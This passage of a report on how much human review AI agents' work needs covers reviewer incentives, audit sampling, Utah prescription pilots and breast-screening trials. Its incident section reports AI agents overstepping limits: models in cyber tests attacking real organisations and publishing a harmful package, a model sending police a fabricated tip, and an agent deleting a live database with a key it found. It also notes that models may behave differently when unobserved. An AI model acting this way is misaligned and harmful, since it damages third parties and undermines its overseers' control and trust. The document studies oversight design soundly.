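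### Experiments on paying for checking

Sentinel pay still needs a proper test on people who review AI agents' work, but several experiments have tested whether money makes people question AI advice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, first explain why ordinary accuracy pay leads people to accept too much of it. A person accepts the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty).

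Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving a task feels like a penny's worth of effort. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on their own will accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. A bonus of 1.25 pence for solving the task correctly without the AI would remove this bias toward accepting answers from a less accurate AI.

The researchers then paid 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose their own. Each of three groups of 60 had a different pay scheme, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

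- **Accuracy pay:** 6 pence for each correct answer.
- **Flat bonus:** 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen it without accepting the AI's.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence for doing the same on images where the AI had low confidence.

| Pay scheme | AI answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images people judge better than the AI | Images completed |
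|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pay | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The flat bonus made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but accuracy fell slightly. Many participants chose to answer for themselves and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% under accuracy pay. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others told the researchers they did it for the bonus.

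The targeted bonus worked better, especially on the images where people had an advantage over the AI. But it also slowed them down, so each person gave about 15.4 correct answers (accuracy multiplied by images completed), compared with 16.3 under accuracy pay. A company with a long queue would accept the slower pace only where errors are expensive. The AI in the experiment was often wrong, so we can learn little from the results about very rare errors.

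A larger bonus did little to improve overall accuracy in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. People working without the AI's help averaged 67.3% accuracy with ordinary pay and 68.9% with the bonus, a difference that could be chance. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But when people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed its mistakes as much with the bonus as without it.

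One possible reason is that the 80% target was too far above most people's results to seem achievable. Showing people search results and quotations, without the AI's opinion, raised accuracy to 73.3% with no bonus. The company might therefore start by making checking easier. The benefit may not last, however, because the same help made no clear difference in a later round, when people had more practice.

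Pay appears to work better with feedback. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* tested the two together on people solving puzzles with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Half of the 450 participants earned 20-cent bonuses and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback. In real work, it may take weeks to learn whether an approval was right, but a company can give instant feedback on a sentinel.

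Even with money at stake, people may do worse with bad advice than with none. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people difficult questions about films, chosen so that the AI was nearly always wrong. In one of their experiments, people who could consult the AI got 10% of the questions right, or 17% when they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. People with neither the AI nor the money got 28% right. For important cases, a company could therefore ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

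### When careless work becomes easier

AI can also make careful work more expensive by making careless work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always succeeds when careful and sometimes succeeds when careless. The employer sees only the result. To make care worthwhile, the pay for success must be at least

extra effort that care requires ÷ chance that careless work fails.

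Suppose careful work takes 10 units of effort, careless work takes 6, and careless work fails 20% of the time. Pay for success must be at least 20 to make careful work worthwhile for the worker. An AI tool then cuts the two efforts to 8 and 2. Both kinds of work are now easier, but the pay must rise to 30 because care takes 6 extra units instead of 4. If the tool also halves the chance that careless work fails, the pay must rise to 60. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes this last effect in investment firms, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks.

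Fahn and colleagues show that an employer who decides careful work is no longer worth paying for may redesign the job around passable work at lower pay, even when careful work would create more value. In oversight, this could reduce the reviewer's job to clicking "approve".

Employers are also worse off when workers bear only part of the harm from mistakes. By default, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) has a person completing a task correctly 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If a worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors and doing the task takes 2.5 units off their payoff, handing it to the AI without checking the result raises the worker's payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 but lowers the employer's from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker is responding to the incentives, not being lazy or misjudging the AI.

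In this model, a slight difference in someone's ability to check can make the difference between, for example, doing the whole task by hand and delegating all of it. Similarly, the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment checked either nothing or everything in almost every review. If people behave this way, a manager may see no gradual decline before checking stops.

Workers may also misjudge the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which people who overrate the AI reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint results worse. Telling reviewers the measured error rate for each kind of task is the obvious remedy, but it may lead those who underrate the AI to do less of the checking the company wanted.

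These papers are theoretical and don't measure how large the effects are in real companies. They suggest making checking easier as well as paying for it. In the model of Yin and colleagues, halving the cost of effort halves every payment. Cachon also argues for making checking easier in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, and values people who can judge which tasks to leave to the AI. This judgment is easier when the AI's weak points are predictable.

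### Professional duty and blame

Besides money, shame can motivate reviewers, since many engineers would be ashamed to have approved a command that destroyed customers' data. This motive depends on the outcome, so it weakens as errors become rarer, just as accuracy pay does. Suppose a missed error distresses a reviewer as much as losing 100 units. In the same model, this distress alone produces full effort when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but only 0.1 effort when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Knowledge at Wharton likewise warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

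Reviewers who feel a duty to do the job properly should stay attentive longer. An engineer who thinks it is wrong to sign off unread code has the same reason to read it however rarely the AI is wrong. Colleagues may strengthen this sense of duty. Holstein et al. cite research in which paid online workers judged more accurately when they also had to consider how their peers would respond.

Some organisations instead hold the reviewer responsible for any error that gets through, which is a weak and unfair incentive. Suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, and each reviewer handles 1,000 tasks a year. Reviewers who check nothing would have a 63% chance of being blamed for at least one error during the year, so more than a third of them would escape blame. Diligent reviewers who catch half of all errors would still have a 39% chance of being blamed.

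Blaming a reviewer is least fair when they could not have caught the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition for responsibility called tracing, which requires a person who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who had 20 seconds to approve a command and could not see which database it would alter does not meet that condition, so more of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the review.

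Sentinels, or planted errors, give a fairer measure because the company can show the same ones to several people. If most reviewers find an error and one person repeatedly misses errors like it, that person may need training or a different job. If almost everyone misses it, the company should change what reviewers see or how much time they have.

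## Lighter review for low-risk work

Reviewers at the hypothetical company will leave its summaries and nearly all its refunds unread, however well it pays them. A small random audit of this low tier lets the company check whether its assumptions about error rates and stakes still hold.

### What a small audit can find

Many AI faults recur. Suppose an update makes the AI confuse two similar products, which spoils 50 of the 10,000 summaries each month. If auditors read a randomly chosen share *s* of the summaries, and the fault occurs *k* times, the chance that they see it at least once is

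1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Each faulty summary has a 1 − *s* chance of being left out of the sample, and the audit misses the fault only if all *k* are left out. Auditing 1% of summaries gives a chance of about 40% of finding this fault in the first month and 78% within three months. Auditing 5% would raise the first month's chance to 92%, but would take 42 hours instead of about eight.

Auditors may not recognise a fault in the work they review. If they catch 60% of the faults they see, the effective audited share is 0.6%, and the chance of finding the fault in the first month falls to 26%. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing an error that happens only once, which is tolerable for a summary but not for a command that deletes a database.

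Audits can also find tasks in the wrong tier. Suppose staff start copying 100 summaries a month into the company's help page, where a mistake costs $500 instead of $5. A 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of these summaries in a month, and a 95% chance within three months. But a sampled summary may be accurate, so an auditor who only looks for mistakes would pass it. Auditors should therefore also record where the output went and what an error in it would have cost.

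The audit takes time from code reviews. At the shadow price of $400 an hour, eight hours a month cost more than $3,000, while all the errors in summaries together cost $2,500. Auditing 100 summaries a quarter is probably enough, with more often spent on refunds, where a sudden rise in errors would cost more. (The Neyman rule gives a more exact split when the aim is to measure error rates.)

### How many clean reviews it takes

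If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tasks are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean reviews, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

The company needs about 600 clean reviews to show that infrastructure commands fail less than 0.5% of the time. It runs only 50 of these commands a month, so this takes a year even if reviewers read every command. If reviewers catch only 60% of bad commands, the company needs 1,000 clean reviews, which takes 20 months.

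A good system can easily fail this test. If the true error rate were 0.1%, one-fifth of the rate the company is trying to rule out, there would still be a 45% chance of at least one bad command in 600. After one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the company would need about 950 reviews in total.

Even a proven error rate of 0.5% would not justify skipping the reviews, because at that rate each one prevents $3,000 of loss for $40. What matters is how often reviewers find something. After *n* clean reviews, they probably find an error in fewer than 3/*n* of cases, so the average review is worth less than 3/*n* times the avoidable loss. It stops being worth its cost when

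clean reviews = 3 × avoidable loss ÷ cost of one review.

| Stream | Clean reviews needed | Time needed if people review every task |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90 | Under two days |
| Code changes | 1,000 | Just over three months |
| Infrastructure commands | 75,000 | 125 years |

The table omits summaries because reviewing one costs more than the error it might prevent. The company already knows the error rate for refunds from a larger audit, so it does not need a run of refunds without errors.

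For rare, high-stakes tasks, building a record good enough to justify lighter review takes too long to be useful. The company can reduce the stakes instead. If tested backups cut the loss from a bad command to $10,000, the number of clean reviews needed falls to 750, which would take 15 months to collect. The company could also stop reviewing commands that only read information, which Claude Code's auto mode already lets through unchecked.

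### Rules for moving tasks between tiers

A track record justifies lighter review only if it comes from the same model doing the same kind of work with the same permissions. Utah has published unusually specific rules on when to relax oversight. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test AI products that state rules would otherwise block, under agreements that initially last up to 12 months.

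Legion Health uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98%. For the next 1,000, physicians review the cases afterwards, and the rate must be above 99%. Then the company moves to monthly random samples, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

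The order makes sense because moving from approval beforehand to review afterwards means patients no longer wait, while the state still gets evidence on every case. Both take the same number of physician hours, which fall only after 1,250 reviews. Legion can pass the first stage with up to 4 disagreements and the second with up to 9, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 4% after the first stage and 1.7% after the second.

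Another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for a much wider range of drugs. The state originally let it leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 in each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A good record on asthma drugs is weak evidence about drugs for high blood pressure. For the same reason, the invented company shouldn't use a good record on $20 refunds to justify leaving $3,000 refunds unread.

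Utah does not advance a pilot just because time has passed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack. The office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

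The state also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a person. Otherwise, a team could improve its record by making the AI less cautious.

Agreement rates need a baseline, because physicians also disagree with each other. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree among themselves. In early data from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. If reviewers agree with the AI much more often than with their colleagues, they may be approving its answers without much thought. Planting errors in the AI's answers would help show whether they are.

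Review should tighten much faster than it relaxes, because missed errors usually do more harm than unnecessary review. In Utah's newer pilots, companies must report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce also asks applicants to plan how they would return to an earlier stage if performance worsened.

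All these events happen after something has gone wrong. The invented company should also tighten review when it changes the system, before any harm appears:

| Event | What the company does at once | When it can relax again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or major update | Returns to the earlier level of review in every stream the model works in | After a new record, or after tests on past work |
| New permission, such as a higher refund limit | Reviews every action that uses the new permission | When those actions have their own record |
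| Serious incident | Reviews every action of that kind | When engineers have found and fixed the cause |
| Five or more errors in a monthly audit of 100 refunds | Audits another 200 refunds that week | If the larger audit puts the error rate below 4.8% |

With a true error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 70%, a monthly audit would find five or more errors by chance about once in six years. If the error rate rose to 10%, the next audit would have an 84% chance of finding at least five. At that error rate, each refund review would be worth $14, about twice its cost.

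If the record resets with each new model, a company that changes models every three months would never finish the roughly three months of clean reviews that code changes need. The company can instead run the new model on past tasks with known answers, which takes days, and use live reviews to confirm the result. But these tests are less reliable if the model recognizes them. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI systems can tell when someone is evaluating them, and they want evaluations that still work when this happens. An agent that behaves well under full review may also behave differently once it can tell that most of its work goes unread, so the company should keep it from learning which actions reviewers will audit.

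### Utah's acne prescriptions

In autumn 2026, Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, a company that treats adults with mild or moderate acne. In the pilot, an AI writes new prescriptions as well as renewing old ones. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

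The state describes stricter review for pilots like this one. In the first stage, two independent physicians approve every prescription. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops", the rules that block treatment for patients such as children and pregnant women. Once sampling begins, physicians review at least 10% of cases a month. The two accounts conflict on how many physicians approve each prescription and how often they sample. The binding terms are in the safety protocol attached to the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

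If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the serious error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. That is good evidence that the AI does not often make serious mistakes physicians can recognise, but almost no evidence about rare ones. An error that harms 1 patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of occurring among 500 patients.

A clean record on hard stops may also rest on few cases. If only 10 of the 500 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the AI caught all 10, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in future. Testers can easily add cases by running the AI on many invented patients who should be turned away.

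Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That still leaves up to 20 patients in 500 for whom they would disagree. The clinician might prefer a different cream for some of these patients, while others might not have acne. Counting all disagreements equally hides the more serious errors, so the company should report them by severity. It could also have physicians prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, to measure agreement without the AI influencing their decisions.

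None of these reviews shows whether the treatment worked. A physician who checks a photograph the next day can judge whether the prescription was reasonable, but a bad skin reaction may appear weeks later. Patients' reports are therefore as important as the sample. With a 10% sample, a fault has to occur 29 times before physicians have a 95% chance of seeing it. That may be acceptable for mild irritation, but for a severe reaction the state relies on someone reporting the first case.

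The limits on what the AI can prescribe probably do more for safety than the first 600 patients' records. It can prescribe only approved creams and gels, and patients can speak to a physician for free at any time. When the state picks pilots, it is similarly less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

A draft law that Utah published on 24 November could change what counts as oversight. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would meet that definition. The draft would not necessarily forbid the later stages, because it has a separate class for systems that act before review under an approved written protocol.

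### One reader or two in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, the largest randomised test of matching review to risk, assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard or to a system in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under that system, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest.

The AI system cut the reading work by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.0 without it. They therefore found more than twice as many cancers per reading with the system.

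The more important question was whether the lighter review missed more. Researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to detect them. The final results came from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

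| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

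The catch rate improved mostly because of the extra cancers found in screening. Some of those might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them had no benefit. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The AI in MASAI both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The marking may explain much of the better detection, so the trial supports using the two together but can't show what sorting alone would have done.

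The biggest difference between the trial and AI agents' work is that a person still read even the lowest-risk mammograms. The trial is therefore evidence for dropping a second reviewer from low-risk work, but not for dropping the only one, as the invented company is considering. The company might apply the result to code changes that both an automated check and a person now examine. Also, one woman's scan has no effect on the next, whereas an agent can repeat the same mistake in a hundred tasks or build later steps on it.

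*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives a reason to keep auditing the lower scores. It found that the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had detected, but only 45.0% of interval cancers, the ones screening had missed. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have been in the group that gets one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers, so it improved only on the cancers radiologists were already finding. A company that compared the versions only on errors its reviewers had caught would have overrated the improvement.

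Swedish researchers could count these misses because patients eventually develop symptoms and doctors diagnose the disease. A company needs a similar way to find misses, such as routinely tracing each complaint or outage to the AI task that caused it, even if nobody reviewed that task.

### Checking only the important data

Clinical researchers have also tested whether monitors can check less. Monitors visit hospitals in a drug or surgery trial and compare the trial's data with patients' records. Traditionally they checked everything, whatever the risk, which was expensive and did little for data quality, according to *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*. In 2016, international guidelines began to advise monitoring in proportion to risk.

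A German project called ADAMON compared the two approaches by randomly assigning whole hospitals to one or the other. One of the trials it included compared two ways of closing an opening in the bowel. *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy* reports that half of the trial's centres got risk-adapted monitoring. Monitors there concentrated on core data: patients' consent, eligibility, treatment, outcomes and any serious adverse events.

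ADAMON concluded that the lighter approach was not inferior. But *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* warns that the study did not show trials can safely do without visits. In some trials, staff reacted so weakly to monitors' findings that systematic problems continued. This could have made the two approaches look more alike than they are, because closer monitoring can't improve a trial if staff don't act on the findings. The study covered only academic trials, although its researchers expect the result to apply more widely.

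The evidence applies only loosely to AI agents, since the monitors were checking hospital staff, who may have taken more care because they expected visits. The method is easier to apply, and a company can use it to check a few important details in each case instead of choosing between a full review and none. If a reviewer takes one minute to compare a refund's amount and account number with the order, and catches half of the wrong refunds, each check prevents an average loss of 2% × 50% × $200, or $2.00, and costs $1.33. The short check therefore saves more than it costs, unlike the full five-minute review, and it prevents $120 of loss per hour of reviewing, compared with $33.60 for the full review.

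### Risk scores for code changes

Meta has applied the same idea to software. A model estimates how likely each code change is to cause an incident in the company's live products. Changes it rates as low-risk can go ahead at sensitive times when Meta would otherwise have stopped nearly all changes.

A score like this would help the invented company, whose reviewers have time for 233 of its 300 monthly code changes. If they skip 67 at random, they leave about two of the nine bad changes unread. If they instead skipped the 67 with the lowest scores, and those contained only 10% of the bad changes, they would prevent about $11,000 more in losses each month without working longer.

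Checking that the score works is slow. If auditors read 10 of the 67 low-scoring changes each month and found nothing wrong, they would need two and a half years to show that fewer than 1% were bad. The company could find out sooner by scoring last year's changes and counting how many of the known bad ones would have gone unread. It should use a model that has not learned from those changes, or the score will look more accurate than it is.

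Results from everyday use are also harder to interpret than those from a randomised trial. Engineers may fix a change because it has a high score, so it never causes an incident and the score looks like a false alarm. If the company then retrains the model on these results, the model may learn to give similar changes lower scores. Randomly assigning the level of review for some changes near the cut-off would avoid this problem.

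Of the three examples, code scoring is closest to the work AI agents do. But a score based on changes that people wrote may be wrong for changes written by agents. Untidy code and a vague description may be warning signs in a person's change, but an agent can make a serious mistake in a tidy change with a confident description. The company should therefore record which changes agents wrote and separately measure how often the score misses problems in them.

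## Failures traced to too little review

A company can safely relax review only if it has correctly judged which work is low-risk. In several incidents in 2026, an AI agent worked with little oversight because its task looked harmless, even though the agent could do serious damage. In other cases, someone signed off on work without really reading it, or the work arrived faster than reviewers could read it.

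### Test runs that reached the real internet

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a common exercise, the model must retrieve hidden data from an invented company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that such a test may appear low-risk because everything in it is fictional. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products so that the tests could measure their full ability. Safety therefore depended on sealing off the test environment.

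Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the environment had an open connection. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about it. In three incidents, models attacked real organisations while trying to complete the exercises. One model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed in the hour or so that it was available.

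The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. It was looking only because OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that its own models had escaped from a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. A fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months, until staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

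Anthropic said in August that it had watched some high-risk tests live, but that for most it had run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. A small sample was unlikely to find these incidents. The first three came from 6 of the 141,006 runs the company searched, so a random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of those runs. A 10% sample would have had a 53% chance of missing all six.

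Before the first run, someone could have checked the environment by trying to open an outside website from inside the test. This takes a minute or two and would have been much easier than looking for the incidents afterward. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

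Live monitoring would also have had plenty of time to work, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of activity. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incidents. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

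At that rate, even light review would have been enough to catch the problem. Someone who read 10 of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. If AISI had run the tests one at a time and read each transcript before starting the next, it would on average have seen the problem by the fourth or fifth run. This would have slowed the tests but probably prevented most of the harm. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default.

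### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

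Anthropic had sorted the model's possible actions by risk. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting other forms. The mistake is easy to make because most web forms are harmless search boxes.

A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of banned ones. The model could have read pages and used search boxes freely, while software held every other submission for approval. This would have delayed some harmless submissions, but that would have mattered little because nobody was waiting for the results of an automated test.

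On 28 September, Anthropic found a fake murder tip that its model had sent to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. It told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them.

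The tip did little direct damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody passed it on to investigators, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. It has since shut down the process that sent the tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Useful tests that need the internet are now delayed because a few actions went unchecked.

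Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip on 9 October, also describes models that exploited a software flaw or worked around a fee to get data. The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every one of them in tests. But Anthropic built the tools after studying these cases, so the tests are weak evidence of how many new kinds of unwanted action the tools would block.

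### A database deleted during routine work

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

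The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted the business for about 30 hours, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

Staging work usually belongs in a low tier because a mistake there affects only test data. But the agent had found a key on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Railway acknowledges that the key had far more access than the work needed (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). A company should therefore set an agent's tier by the most harmful action its access allows, whatever the task description says.

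Nobody had to approve the deletion. An approval prompt might have prevented it, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer who saw just the command could not have told that the volume held live data. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 people approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous.

A way to undo the deletion would have been more reliable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the route the agent used deleted it immediately, so even a monitor that raised an alert within a minute would have been too late. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to that route, so an audit the next morning would now be soon enough to catch a similar mistake.

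Both accounts come from companies with an interest in how the incident is explained. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab stresses how agents differ from people and promotes Railway's tools for agents. They agree on the broad access and the missing delay, the facts that matter most for oversight.

### Signatures without a review

Some organisations put work in a tier that requires a person's approval but give that person almost no time to review it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month.

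Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the two months. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors who signed could have caught almost no errors that required reading it. The times came from Cigna's own records, so the company could have noticed the problem from the average time per decision, without reviewing a single case.

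The public evidence does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna calls the ProPublica report misleading and inflammatory, and says the lawsuits that followed misunderstand how the process works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

In March 2025, a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's use of algorithms to deny health claims go ahead, relying on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care is needed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts (Bloomberg Government, *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*). By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties were still exchanging evidence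 (*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the denials were lawful.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court case from 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and the resulting filing cited court decisions that did not exist. A second lawyer at the firm signed it. He later told the court that he had read it for flow and looked for large grammatical errors.

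The airline's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they kept defending the citations after others questioned them. The filing's reviewer had checked only the quality of the writing, the part a language model is least likely to get wrong. Looking up the six invented cases in a legal database would have taken perhaps half an hour.

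Deloitte made a similar mistake in a report for which the Australian government paid about A$440,000. The report assessed a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government published the report in July 2025, and some weeks later Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

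Deloitte published a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed. The corrected version listed 127 references, down from 141. If 14 of the original references were bad, someone who looked up ten at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. At three minutes per reference, checking ten would take half an hour and checking all 141 would take about seven hours, which is little for a contract of that size.

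In both cases, the missing check needed hardly any expertise. A clerk or a simple program can look up whether a source exists, so an expert can spend their time judging whether it supports the argument. If an organisation asks an expert to "review the report", the expert may not do either check.

### More code than reviewers can read

Software companies have the best data on what happens when AI increases the volume of work. For *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes into the main codebase than those on teams that used it little. Their changes were 154% larger on average, reviews took 91% longer, and bugs per developer were 9% higher.

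These figures imply that each change had about 45% fewer bugs on the teams that used AI heavily (1.09 ÷ 1.98 = 0.55). The total still rose because those teams made so many more changes. Some bugs take months to surface, so the count may be too low for the newest code.

Cortex's 2026 benchmark report found a worse trend. From one year to the next, changes per author rose by 20% and incidents per change by 23.5%, which together mean about 48% more incidents per author. This does not necessarily conflict with Faros's result, because Faros compared bugs between teams and Cortex compared incidents between years. Both results point to more faults in total for the same number of people.

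In December 2025, CodeRabbit directly compared AI-assisted and human-written code in 470 changes to open-source projects. It found 10.8 issues per AI-assisted change and 6.5 per human-written one. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer and used it to count the issues. Faros and Cortex sell software for managing engineering teams, so all three companies gain if customers worry about this problem. None of them assigned AI tools at random, and teams that adopt AI early may already work faster or take on riskier projects.

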